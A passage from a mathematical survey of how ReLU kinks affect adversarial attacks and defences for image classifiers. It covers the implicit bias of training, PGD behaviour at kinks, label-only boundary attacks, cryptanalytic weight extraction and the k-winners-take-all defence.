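$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}.$$

As training continues, the numerator approaches half the starting value of $w_1 - b_1 + w_2 + b_2$. The denominator grows only logarithmically, because the gradient of the exponential loss becomes tiny once the network classifies the points correctly. The exceptional starting values, for which the numerator's limit is zero, form a null set, which a random start avoids.

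For example, suppose the weights start at $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$, both biases start at zero, and the step size is 0.05. The threshold then starts at exactly 0, the best possible position. Training moves it to about 0.14 within the first thousand steps. It falls back to 0.11 after 20,000 steps, but takes about $10^{44}$ steps to reach 0.01.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this prohibitively slow and think larger networks are unlikely to be faster. The harm in this example is modest, though, because even with the worst threshold an attacker has to move the input 1 by 0.86. The researchers also prove a lower bound on the threshold's error for a range of similar starting values, and that bound never exceeds 0.024. So training does quite well on two points, even though the data don't determine the threshold.

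### Smaller weights can mean less robustness

Training can do much worse in high dimensions. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer and $m$ training inputs in $d$ dimensions, each of length $\sqrt{d}$ and nearly orthogonal to the others. They first prove that a robust network exists. It has one hidden unit per training input, with a bias that keeps the unit off at all the other training inputs. An attacker has to change an input by a fixed fraction of its length to fool this network.

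They then prove that training doesn't find such a network. The proof is about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the exponential or logistic loss. Once the network classifies all training examples correctly, its parameters keep growing without limit, since larger outputs further reduce the loss. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had shown that the direction of the parameter vector converges to a stationary point of

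$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network's output and the labels $y_i$ are 1 and $-1$. Roughly speaking, training looks for small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This tendency of training toward certain solutions, which nobody built into the loss, is its implicit bias.

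An example by Vardi and colleagues shows how small weights can harm robustness. There are $d$ training inputs $x_j$, each along its own coordinate axis, half of them with label 1 and half with label $-1$. Two networks with one unit per training input both give every example a score of exactly 1:

$$\sum_j y_j \, \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{2}{d}\, x_j^\top x - 1\Big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j y_j \, \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{d}\, x_j^\top x\Big).$$

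In the network with biases of $-1$, at each training input, every unit except that input's own is well below its threshold. Fooling this network takes a perturbation of length at least $\sqrt{d}/2$, or about 28 for $d = 3072$. The network without biases has smaller weights, so it is better by the criterion above, but each training input lies exactly on the kinks of all the other units. From an input with label 1, an attacker can take a small step toward all inputs with label $-1$ at once, which slightly activates $d/2$ units that all lower the score. A step of length $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$ changes the score from 1 to $-1$, whatever the dimension.

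The general theorem covers every stationary point of the minimization problem. It gives one direction that works for all training examples, the sum of the training inputs multiplied by their labels:

$$z = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i.$$

For a suitable $\eta > 0$, subtracting $z$ from any training input with label 1, or adding it to any with label $-1$, flips the network's prediction. If each class makes up a fixed share of the data, the length of $z$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/m}$. When $m$ is proportional to $d$, this bound is a constant, while the inputs have length $\sqrt{d}$.

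For the proof, Vardi and colleagues use the fact that at a stationary point, the weights $w_j$ of each hidden unit are a combination of training inputs:

$$w_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i \, y_i \, s_{ij} \, x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

Here $v_j$ is the unit's output weight and $s_{ij}$ is the slope of its ReLU at example $i$. If $v_j$ is positive, the inputs with label 1 enter with a plus sign and the others with a minus sign. Subtracting $z$ therefore lowers the pre-activation of every unit that raises the score and raises that of every unit that lowers it. The inputs are nearly at right angles, so the cross terms are too small to reverse this. Some of the units that lower the score may be off at first. The first part of the step brings them to their thresholds, and the rest reduces the score from 1 to $-1$ or less.

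If a training input lies on a unit's kink, $s_{ij}$ can take any value between 0 and 1, and the proof works for every such value. The network's vulnerability therefore doesn't depend on which slope we choose at the kinks, even if many training inputs lie on them.

The theorem's condition on the number of examples is very restrictive:

$$m \le \frac{d + 1}{3\,(\max_{i \ne j} |x_i^\top x_j| + 1)}.$$

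For $d = 3072$, this allows 1,024 examples if they are exactly at right angles. With random inputs, the typical inner product is about 55, so the condition allows only about eight examples. Vardi and colleagues therefore also trained networks on random inputs with random labels, using up to $d^{1.5}$ examples. A single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ still flipped every example whose score was close to the lowest, and these made up at least 92% of the training set. Changing the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made hardly any difference.

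These experiments continued until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, far longer than people usually train. The theorem also covers only the training inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the data form clusters with nearly unrelated centres, gradient flow leads to networks that classify new data well but are not robust.

### Directions that training never changes

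Vardi and colleagues' perturbation is a combination of training inputs, so training at least affects how the network responds to it. There may also be directions in which the training inputs never vary at all. For a unit in the first layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights has the form

$$\nabla_{w_j} L = \sum_i c_{ij} \, x_i,$$

where the numbers $c_{ij}$ depend on the rest of the network. This is a combination of training inputs, so plain gradient descent can change $w_j$ only within the subspace that the inputs span. The part of $w_j$ at right angles to that subspace keeps its initial value forever.

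Pixels that are always black, with value 0, are the simplest case. Their weights have a gradient of zero, so they keep their random initial values throughout training. These weights also have no effect on the output for any training image, so they don't influence how the other parameters develop.

An attacker can exploit the initial weights on the always-black pixels by brightening those pixels. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope of the output with respect to such a pixel is the sum, over all active units, of the initial weight times the output weight. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the squared output weights of the active units add up to 1, the slope also has a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 such pixels, the attacker can brighten the roughly 50 that have a positive slope by 0.3 each, which raises the output by about 0.6 as long as no unit switches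 on or off. Whether this changes the label depends on how large the score is. If the initial weights were a tenth of the size, the output would rise by only 0.06.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi studied this question for data in a low-dimensional subspace. Min and Vidal cite this work as showing that adversarial examples exist when the data are approximately low-dimensional and the initial weights are large. Training leaves the network random in directions the data don't use, and random ReLU networks are often easy to fool.

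The calculation also suggests remedies. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would gradually remove the unused part. Adding noise to the training images would give the black pixels non-zero values, so their weights would receive a gradient. Adversarial training should have a similar effect, because attacks that brighten black pixels also give them non-zero values. These remedies prevent arbitrary initial values from determining what the network does outside the data, although they don't make the data more varied.

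### Networks that learn the clusters

Standard training can also lead to robust networks, if the network suits the data. The work by Min and Vidal from 2024 compares two classifiers for the $K$ clusters described above. One adds up the inner products $\mu_k^\top x$ with all cluster centres $\mu_k$ of a class before applying the ReLU, so it has one hidden unit per class. The other has a hidden unit for every cluster and raises the ReLU's output to a power $p$:

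$$\sum_{k \in +} \text{ReLU}(\mu_k^\top x)^p - \sum_{k \in -} \text{ReLU}(\mu_k^\top x)^p.$$

Both classifiers are accurate on new data if the noise is small, but their robustness is very different. Suppose there are 100 clusters and $x$ is the centre of a cluster in the positive class. An attacker can move $x$ by a distance $r$ away from all positive centres and toward all negative ones, which changes each inner product by $r/\sqrt{100} = r/10$. In the classifier with one unit per class, these changes add up and the output falls from 1 to $1 - 10r$, so a perturbation of length 0.1 brings it to zero.

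With $p = 3$ and $r = 0.5$, the inner product with $x$'s own centre is still 0.95, which contributes $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$. If half of the clusters are negative, they together contribute only $50 \times 0.05^3 \approx 0.006$. Cubing shrinks the small inner products so much that the attacker can no longer rely on their sum and has to move toward a single negative centre. This takes a perturbation of about 0.71, the most that any classifier can withstand.

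Min and Vidal conjectured in 2024 that, starting from small random weights, gradient flow leads to the fragile classifier with ordinary ReLUs and to the robust one with $p \ge 3$. Their activation also divides by a power of the length of the unit's weights. They trained networks with 2,000 hidden units on ten clusters, and the networks came close to the predicted classifiers in both cases. Larger values of $p$ also made networks more robust at telling even from odd MNIST digits, although real digits don't satisfy the assumptions about the data.

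A year later, Min and Vidal proved the positive part of the conjecture for $p > 2$. If the clusters are tight enough, the network withstands perturbations of almost 0.71 without adversarial training. They also report that others have since proved the negative part, about ordinary ReLUs. Raising a ReLU to a power above 1 also removes its kink, but this doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because in one of their experiments a network with the smooth activation tanh was not robust either.

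The proof uses the squared error instead of a typical classification loss and requires small initial weights. It also assumes that each cluster has at least one unit whose initial weights point clearly toward its centre. In high dimensions, random initial weights don't satisfy this assumption because they are nearly at right angles to all the centres. In Min and Vidal's experiments, training from random weights still led to the robust classifier.

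## Do the strongest attacks end at kinks, and can attackers find them?

The point in the perturbation ball where the loss is highest can lie exactly on a kink. Suppose the input is a single number, the perturbation ball is the interval from $-1$ to $1$, and the loss is

$$\ell(x) = 1 - |x - 0.3|.$$

The loss is highest at 0.3, which is also the only point where it has no derivative.

PGD with a fixed step jumps back and forth across this kink, as gradient descent did across kinks in training. With steps of 0.1 and a start at $-0.52$, it ends up alternating between 0.28 and 0.38. From a random start, it has probability zero of landing exactly on the kink at 0.3.

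Missing the maximum barely weakens the attack, since the loss at 0.28 is 0.98 and the maximum is 1. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, an attack that ends $\delta$ away from the best point reaches a loss at most $L\delta$ below the maximum. Here PGD alternates between two points one step apart, with the maximum between them, so the nearer one is at most half a step away. The attacker can get closer by shortening the steps and keeping the best point found so far.

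Also, the attacker needs only a wrong answer, not the maximum loss. Suppose the network errs wherever the loss exceeds 0.95, which happens between 0.25 and 0.35. PGD with steps of 0.2 can miss this interval by alternating between 0.2 and 0.4, but any step shorter than 0.1 eventually lands in it. PGD with ever shorter steps fails only if the network errs at 0.3 alone, which for a continuous network requires an exact tie between scores.

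The constant $L$ can be large for images. If the loss has a slope of 0.01 in each of 3,072 pixel values, missing the attack's best point by 0.001 in every value lowers the loss by about 0.03. This matters only if the attack barely succeeds at its best point.

### Corners and kinks

Inside a linear region, the scores are linear in the input and the cross-entropy loss is convex (it never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph). Both kinds of function reach their maximum on a polyhedron at one of its corners.

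The boundaries of the units cut the perturbation box into such polyhedra, so the loss in the box is highest at a corner of one of them. With $n$ pixels, at least $n$ faces meet at each corner. On each face, either a pixel is at the limit of its range or a unit is at its threshold. So if $k$ pixels are strictly inside their ranges at this corner, at least $k$ units are at their thresholds. For example, the loss $x_1 - |x_2 - 0.3|$ on the square from $-1$ to $1$ is highest at $(1, 0.3)$, where one pixel is at its limit and the other is on a kink.

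A kink can be a maximum of the loss only if the slope falls across it, as at the top of a roof. In a network with one hidden layer and two classes, units that raise the wrong class's score relative to the correct one bend the loss upward, and units that lower it bend the loss downward. If every unit that switches inside the perturbation box bends the loss upward, the loss is convex there and is highest at a corner. If no unit switches inside the box, FGSM finds the best corner in one step.

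When the loss is neither convex nor concave, finding its maximum can be hard. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, note that mixed-integer programming can find the smallest successful perturbation exactly, but only for small problems and certain networks. Attackers using PGD look only for a local maximum, and they may not find one.

### When kinks get in the way

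An attack can fail because it starts at a kink. Consider a ReLU network without biases and an all-black image, stored as zeros. Every pre-activation is zero whatever the weights are, so with $\text{ReLU}'(0) = 0$ backpropagation returns a zero gradient. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, which makes the network seem robust even though its scores are all tied at this image and small perturbations in different directions usually produce different labels. PGD's random start avoids the problem, because some units are normally active at the new starting point and pass a gradient.

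A kink can also mislead an attack that never lands on it. Suppose the perturbation ball is the interval from $-0.3$ to $0.3$ around the input 0, and

$$\ell(x) = \max\big(-0.1\,(x - 0.01),\; x - 0.01\big).$$

The loss has a kink at 0.01, which is its minimum. At 0 the slope is $-0.1$, so FGSM moves left to $-0.3$, where the loss is only 0.031. The loss at the other end of the ball is 0.29. PGD with a random start reaches this higher-loss end if it starts to the right of the kink, which happens with probability 0.48. With five random starts, it misses that end only about 4% of the time. The kink has measure zero, but it separates two regions of positive volume with different gradients.

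With two pixels, PGD can fail for almost every starting point. Take the loss

$$\ell(x_1, x_2) = -2\,|x_1 + x_2| - |x_1 - x_2|,$$

which is highest at the origin. The first term is twice as steep as the second, so both components of the gradient always have the sign that reduces $|x_1 + x_2|$. PGD uses only these signs, so it moves both pixels by the same amount in the same direction and never changes $x_1 - x_2$ (unless it hits the edge of the ball). From $(0.6, -0.2)$ it crosses the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ back and forth while $x_1 - x_2$ stays at 0.8, so the loss never rises above $-0.8$, although the maximum is 0. Shorter steps don't help. Following the gradient itself would work, because the gradients on the two sides of the line differ in size as well as in sign, and alternating between them gradually reduces $x_1 - x_2$.

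An attack that ends within $\delta$ of the maximizer falls short of the maximum by at most $L\delta$, but this doesn't guarantee that PGD gets that close. We need experiments to find out whether this matters for real networks.

To search for adversarial examples, Liang and colleagues adapted PyGRANSO, a general optimizer that only needs functions to be differentiable almost everywhere. They compared the resulting method, PWCF, with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The figures below are the percentages of images that the networks still classified correctly after each method had used two different losses, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

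| Data and type of distance | APGD | PWCF | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, Euclidean | 80.92 | 80.87 | 80.77 |
| CIFAR10, largest pixel change | 67.33 | 68.17 | 67.26 |
| ImageNet-100, Euclidean | 40.86 | 40.60 | 40.46 |
| ImageNet-100, largest pixel change | 45.20 | 47.72 | 45.12 |

Adding PWCF to APGD lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. If kinks often kept APGD away from much better points, an optimizer built for kinks should have found many more adversarial examples. But PWCF is an imperfect reference. With the cross-entropy loss alone and a limit on the largest pixel change, it was a much weaker attack than APGD on CIFAR10, leaving accuracy at 88.71% rather than 69.44%. The comparison also doesn't account for adversarial examples that both methods miss.

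### Why one step can be enough

In many networks, the gradient hardly changes over the distance an attack covers, so kinks make little difference. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove this for untrained networks of the form

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \, \text{ReLU}(w_j^\top x),$$

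where each $a_j$ is randomly 1 or $-1$, the weights are Gaussian with $w_j$ of length about 1, and the input has $d$ dimensions and length $\sqrt{d}$. The sign of $f$ is the label.

The output and the length of the gradient are both typically around 0.7, whatever the dimension. If $f$ were linear, a step of length about 1 along the gradient would therefore bring the output to zero. For $d = 3072$ the input has length 55, so this step changes it by about 2%.

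The function isn't linear along the path, because some units switch on or off. A step of length 2 in a direction chosen independently of the weights changes each pre-activation by about $2/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.036$. Only the roughly 1% of units with pre-activations about that close to zero can switch. Together, they contribute a vector of length about 0.11 to the gradient, or 15% of the gradient's length. The path crosses many kinks, but each one changes the gradient only slightly.

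An attacker's direction depends on the weights, so Bubeck and colleagues have to bound the change in the gradient for all short perturbations at once. They check a fine grid of perturbations and then extend the bound to the points in between. With a smooth activation, the gradient can't change much between neighbouring grid points. With ReLU it can jump however close the points are, so they count the units that switch on or off. They show that at most about $4d$ units switch between a grid point and its neighbours. If the number of units $k$ is much larger than $d$, these contribute only about $\sqrt{d/k}$ to the gradient. For narrower networks, they use the fact that few units have pre-activations close enough to zero to switch.

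By the theorem, a single step along the gradient changes the label with high probability, and the required step length doesn't grow with the dimension. Bubeck and colleagues also tested 100 random networks on 100 random inputs each, choosing the step length separately for each input. With one hidden layer, a single step changed every label once $d$ and $k$ were larger than 50. The same happened with up to six hidden layers, but only in larger networks.

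### Kinks in deeper networks

In a deeper network, a unit that switches affects every later layer. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, handle this by splitting the change of the gradient into one term per layer. With two hidden layers and no biases, the gradient is the product

$$\nabla f(x) = W_3 \, D_2(x) \, W_2 \, D_1(x) \, W_1,$$

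where $W_i$ is the weight matrix of layer $i$ and $D_i(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit in that layer that is on at $x$ and a 0 for every unit that is off. The difference between the gradients at $x$ and $y$ is then

$$W_3 D_2(x) W_2 \big[D_1(x) - D_1(y)\big] W_1 + W_3 \big[D_2(x) - D_2(y)\big] W_2 D_1(y) W_1.$$

The first bracket has non-zero entries only for units in the first layer that switch between $x$ and $y$, and the second only for such units in the second layer. Bartlett and colleagues bound how many units switch in each layer and how much the other matrices can amplify the effect. They don't require the gradient to change continuously. Their condition is

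$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x + v)\| \le \epsilon + \phi(\|v\|),$$

with the right-hand side much smaller than the gradient itself. Here $\phi$ is an increasing function, and $\epsilon$ allows for sudden jumps at kinks. The wider the network, the smaller this $\epsilon$ can be.

The proof also has to cover units whose input is exactly zero. With a tiny but positive probability, all units in one layer are off, and the next layer receives only zeros. A coin toss decides whether such a unit counts as on or off. Its output is zero either way, so the network's function stays the same, but every unit is on with probability exactly one half. The theorem excludes only the input $x = 0$, as does the ReLU theorem by Bubeck and colleagues.

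The result holds for a fixed number of layers, and the bound on the required perturbation grows exponentially with depth. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that extremely deep random networks compute nearly constant functions, so such networks don't have adversarial examples of this kind.

Both papers limit how wide the network can be. Montanari and Wu (2023) remove this limit in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*. For two-layer networks, they require only that the activation is continuous and not constant, and that its derivative exists and is continuous almost everywhere and doesn't grow too fast. They prove that the network is nearly linear along the gradient at the input, but they don't prove this for every direction. So for an attack along that gradient on a random network, we can safely ignore the points without a derivative.

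The point with the highest loss may be on a kink even when the gradient is nearly constant, but the near-constancy limits how much higher the loss there can be than after a single gradient step. Suppose the perturbation ball is Euclidean and the gradient anywhere in it differs from the gradient at the center by at most a tenth of the length of the center gradient. Then a step from the center to the edge along that gradient raises the loss by at least 0.9 times the gradient's length times the radius. No point in the ball can raise it by more than 1.1 times that product, so one step achieves at least about 82% of the largest possible increase.

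### Trained networks

Results for random weights describe networks before training, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, 2024) measured this in two adversarially robust networks, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. From each test image they moved in 100 small steps to a point in the perturbation ball and recorded how much the gradient had changed, relative to its length at the image.

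The gradient hardly changed in random directions. It also changed very little with each small step in the direction of the gradient, but those changes added up to a larger total. The average total was about the same for both datasets, although ImageNet images have almost 50 times as many pixel values. A linear approximation at the image predicted fairly well how the scores would change on the way to an adversarial example.

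The MALT attack uses this near-linearity to choose which wrong class to aim for. For a linear classifier, the distance to another class is the gap in score divided by the slope, which is the length of the difference between the two classes' gradients. A class 3 points behind with a slope of 10 is 0.3 away, whereas a class 1 point behind with a slope of 2 is 0.5 away. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, aims at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. MALT aims at the nine nearest by this formula and then runs APGD.

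Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack on nine robust networks. MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on up to 0.07% more of the test images. On ImageNet, it was about five times as fast. In one of the extra successes, the right target class ranked only 52nd by score. The gradient at the original image was therefore a good guide to where the errors were, even though the attack took many steps to reach them.

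This evidence has limits. The ImageNet network whose gradients Melamed and colleagues measured is a Swin transformer, which normally uses a smooth activation instead of ReLU, so we can learn little about ReLU kinks from its gradients. Their theorem also assumes a smooth activation. The scores looked less linear for an image on which AutoAttack had failed, and Melamed and colleagues suspect that networks are less linear in the directions where adversarial examples are hard to find. If so, near-linearity explains the easy attacks, and kinks or curvature could matter more for images on which attacks fail.

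Trained networks aren't always linear enough for a one-step attack to work. Bubeck and colleagues point out that adversarial training can make a network fairly robust to one-step attacks but leave it vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

### Searching along the decision boundary

Some attackers see only the label. In *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), Chen, Jordan and Wainwright use the boundary where the label changes, which is easy to find even though it normally has measure zero. The attacker queries the midpoint between an image that the network gets right and one that it gets wrong, then repeats this on the half of the segment where the label changes. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), the search stops at a tolerance of $d^{-3/2}$ times the distance to the original image. For $d = 3{,}072$ pixel values, this takes about 18 queries.

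From a point $x_t$ on the boundary, the attack estimates which way leads deeper into the error region. It draws random directions $u_b$ of length 1 and computes

$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b,$$

where $\phi$ is 1 if the network is wrong and $-1$ if it is right. On a flat boundary, this average points at right angles to it. The attack takes a step in that direction and then searches back toward the original image until it meets the boundary again, usually closer than before.

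Chen and colleagues prove that an idealised version with exact gradients converges, but they assume that the difference between the scores is twice differentiable. Their proof that the estimate points in the right direction assumes that the gradient doesn't change too fast near $x_t$. ReLU networks violate both assumptions wherever the boundary has a bend. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) also proves convergence for a different label-only attack, provided the boundary is smooth.

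The closest error can lie exactly on such a bend. Suppose the original input is $(0, 0)$ and the network errs where

$$S(x) = x_1 - 1 - |x_2|$$

is positive. The error region is a wedge with its tip at $(1, 0)$, and the tip is the closest point to the original. The theorem says that the direction from the original to the current point gradually lines up with the gradient of $S$. In this example it never does, because the gradient is $(1, -1)$ or $(1, 1)$ on the two sides of the wedge, and the angle between it and that direction is always more than 45 degrees.

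The attack still works here. On either side of the tip, the gradient leads back toward the middle, so the attack approaches the tip as its steps shrink. At the tip, the estimate points straight into the wedge by symmetry. The smoothness assumption therefore seems to matter more for the proof than for the attack. The hard-label attack from 2018 also succeeds against boosted decision trees, whose outputs are not differentiable.

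### Reading a unit's weights from its kink

An attacker can also search for the kinks to steal the network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) builds on the fact that the second derivative of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere. The exceptions are points where a unit is exactly at its threshold, and there the second derivative reveals that unit's weights.

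One unit is enough to show how this works. Suppose the hidden network is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(3x_1 + 4x_2 - 1),$$

and the attacker can ask for its output at any input. They set $x_2 = 0$ and vary $x_1$. Near $x_1 = 0$ the output is 0 with slope 0, and near $x_1 = 1$ it is 4 with slope 6. The two straight lines meet at $x_1 = \frac{1}{3}$. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a test for whether this is the only kink in the interval. The attacker queries the meeting point and checks that the output there agrees with the two lines. If it doesn't, they divide the interval and search each half.

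At the kink, the attacker moves a short distance $h$ both ways along each axis. Writing $x^*$ for the kink and $e_i$ for the direction of pixel $i$, they compute

$$\frac{f(x^* + h e_i) + f(x^* - h e_i) - 2 f(x^*)}{h}.$$

This gives 6 for the first pixel and 8 for the second, which are the absolute values of the weights, 3 and 4, times the output weight. Moving both pixels together gives 14, so the two weights have the same sign (with opposite signs it would be 2). The unit's boundary is therefore the line through $(\frac{1}{3}, 0)$ perpendicular to $(3, 4)$, which is $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 1$. If the network had other units in the same layer, they would normally be away from their own kinks at this point, so their contributions would be linear and cancel out of the formula.

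The attacker can't separate the output weight from the scale of the input weights, but doesn't need to, because doubling one and halving the other leaves the function unchanged. In a larger network, the attacker needs extra work to determine on which side of the boundary the unit is active.

With one hidden layer, a random line crosses each unit's boundary exactly once, as *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) notes, so a single line can reveal a kink for every unit. In deeper layers, the boundaries bend where earlier units switch, and *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) points out that the attacker doesn't know at first which unit or layer a kink belongs to. Carlini and colleagues recover the first layer, remove its effect and repeat the procedure on the next layer. Later layers are harder because a kink reveals a unit's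 weights only for the earlier units that are on at that point. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes how attackers combine several kinks of the same unit to fill in the missing weights.

Carlini and colleagues extracted an MNIST network with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ on any valid input. Their attack needs the exact numerical output in 64-bit precision, knowledge of the architecture and the freedom to query any input. The only assumption they consider fundamental is that the activation is piecewise linear.

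More recent attacks need only the network's labels. The decision boundary is flat within each linear region and can bend only where a unit switches, so an attacker can find kinks by following the boundary and looking for bends. It is less clear how the work required grows with the size of the network, and *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) raises this question in its title.

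Extraction gives an attacker the parameters, and Carlini and colleagues note that adversarial examples are easy to generate with full access to a model. An attacker who has a copy can run PGD with exact gradients and as many restarts as they like, without further queries. The 3 million extraction queries would take a little over a day at 1,800 requests per minute, the limit that Chen and colleagues report for Google's image service in 2019.

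However, extraction doesn't create new errors, and it doesn't change the results of robustness tests with PGD, because those tests already give the attacker full access. It matters for systems whose owners rely on keeping the parameters secret. Even there, the required precision may be an obstacle, because a service that accepts only ordinary images with 256 levels per pixel value doesn't let the attacker query points as close to a kink as this method needs.

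## Can discontinuities protect a network?

Kinks hardly hinder an attacker in networks where each one changes the slope only a little. A jump in the output might be a better obstacle, because the gradient on one side of a jump contains no information about the value on the other side. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, built a defence on this idea. They replace every ReLU with a k-winners-take-all activation (k-WTA), which compares all the values in a layer, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

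$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is one of the } k \text{ largest values,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If two units tie for the last place, the one with the lower index wins. The number of winners is a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the layer's width, usually 0.1 or 0.2.

### A change of winner

Take a layer with three units that receive a single number $x$:

$$y_1 = 1 - x, \qquad y_2 = 1 - 2x, \qquad y_3 = 0.5.$$

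The output weights are 2, $-3$ and 1, and the network keeps only the largest hidden value. For small positive $x$, unit 1 has the largest value, so the output is $2(1 - x)$. For negative $x$, unit 2 does, so the output is $-3(1 - 2x)$. Moving $x$ from 0.001 to $-0.001$ therefore changes the output from 1.998 to $-3.006$.

Two units have the same value $y^*$ when they swap places, so if unit $j$ replaces unit $i$, the output jumps by $(w_j - w_i)\,y^*$, where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the output weights. In this example, the jump is $(-3 - 2) \times 1 = -5$. A ReLU also switches units on and off, but only when their value is zero, so the output doesn't jump.

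With two winners instead of one, units 1 and 2 both stay on near $x = 0$, and the jump there disappears. The only remaining jump is at $x = 0.25$, where unit 3 replaces unit 2. It has size 2, partly because the second-largest value is only 0.5 there. Xiao and colleagues prefer a small $\gamma$ because with fewer winners, units swap at a larger value, which makes the jumps larger.

Suppose a positive output is correct and an attacker may move $x = 0.05$ by up to 0.1. With one winner, the output is 1.9 and its slope is $-2$, so a gradient attack increases $x$ to lower the output. At the edge of the perturbation ball, $x = 0.15$, the output is still 1.7. The errors are between $-0.05$ and 0, where the output is about $-3$. They fill a quarter of the ball, but the attack misses them because the gradient at 0.05 leads it in the opposite direction.

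### Many jumps for the attacker, few for training

Xiao and colleagues claim that jumps are dense in input space, so attacks that follow gradients fail, but sparse in parameter space, so training still works.

The theorem behind the claim about inputs covers one layer of $l$ units with random Gaussian weights and zero biases. Multiplying an input $x$ by a positive number doesn't change which units win, so only changes perpendicular to $x$ matter. If $x$ has $m$ dimensions and

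$$l \ge C \, \frac{m}{\gamma\beta} \, \log \frac{m}{\gamma\beta}$$

for a sufficiently large constant $C$, then with probability at least $1 - 2^{-m}$, every perpendicular change at least $\sqrt{\beta}$ times as long as $x$ changes the set of winners. (The full proof also requires $\gamma < 0.48$ and excludes layers in which some unit has unusually large weights.)

This condition requires a very wide layer. For a CIFAR10 image with typical pixel values of 0.5 and changes of 0.031 per value, $\beta$ is $(0.031/0.5)^2 \approx 0.0038$. With $m = 3072$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the layer would need about 130 million units even if $C$ were 1. The widest layer of a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR10 has 65,536 units.

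The theorem requires so many units because it covers all directions at once. In a typical direction, jumps are common in much narrower layers. We can estimate their frequency by scaling the pre-activations of a random layer to a standard normal distribution. The top tenth begins at 1.28, where the density is about 0.18. Changing the input by a fraction $t$ of its length shifts each pre-activation by $t$ times a standard normal variable. In a layer of 65,536 units, about $65{,}536 \times 0.18 \times 0.4\,t \approx 4{,}600\,t$ units leave the top tenth and as many others replace them, which is one swap for every 0.02% change in the input. A PGD step of 0.003 per pixel value changes the image by about 0.6%, which causes nearly 30 swaps in this layer alone.

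However, "dense" here only means that the jumps are closely spaced. A layer has finitely many possible sets of winners, and Xiao and colleagues prove that the inputs with the same set form a convex region. The jumps lie on the flat boundaries between these regions, so they have measure zero and, unlike the rational numbers, leave open space between them. The gradient exists at almost every input, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as undefined, and an attack from a random start will hardly ever land on a jump. The gradient still misleads the attack because it is valid only up to the nearest boundary, and a normal step crosses many boundaries.

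The theorem behind the claim about training also concerns a single random layer, with a finite set of training inputs, no two of which point in the same direction. If the layer is wide enough, with high probability no two of these inputs share a winner. We could then fit each input's label by adjusting output weights that affect none of the others.

But the theorem keeps the number of winners $k$ fixed while the width grows, so $\gamma$ must become tiny. With $\gamma = 0.1$, every input uses a tenth of the units, so at most ten inputs can have non-overlapping sets of winners, whereas CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the sets overlap in practice. They argue informally that the jumps almost disappear from the training loss, because a weight update changes the winners for only a few examples and the loss averages over many. Their plot of the loss during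 training looks mostly smooth.

The theory of conservative fields, which justified ignoring kinks in training, can't fill this gap because it requires that integrating the gradient along a path gives the change in the function. This fails when the path crosses a jump. In the three-unit example, the slope is 6 for negative $x$ and $-2$ for small positive $x$. Integrating from $-0.05$ to $0.15$ gives $0.05 \times 6 - 0.15 \times 2 = 0$, but the output rises by 5.

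Training works in the experiments, but it converges slowly when $\gamma$ is 0.2 or less. To reach $\gamma = 0.1$ without adversarial training, Xiao and colleagues start at 0.2 and lower it by 0.005 after every two passes through the data.

### The reported robustness

Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with ReLU and with k-WTA at $\gamma = 0.1$. The table gives the percentage of test images the networks classified correctly, without an attack and under the strongest of several attacks, which included PGD with 40 steps. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon = 0.031$ for CIFAR10 and 0.047 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness.

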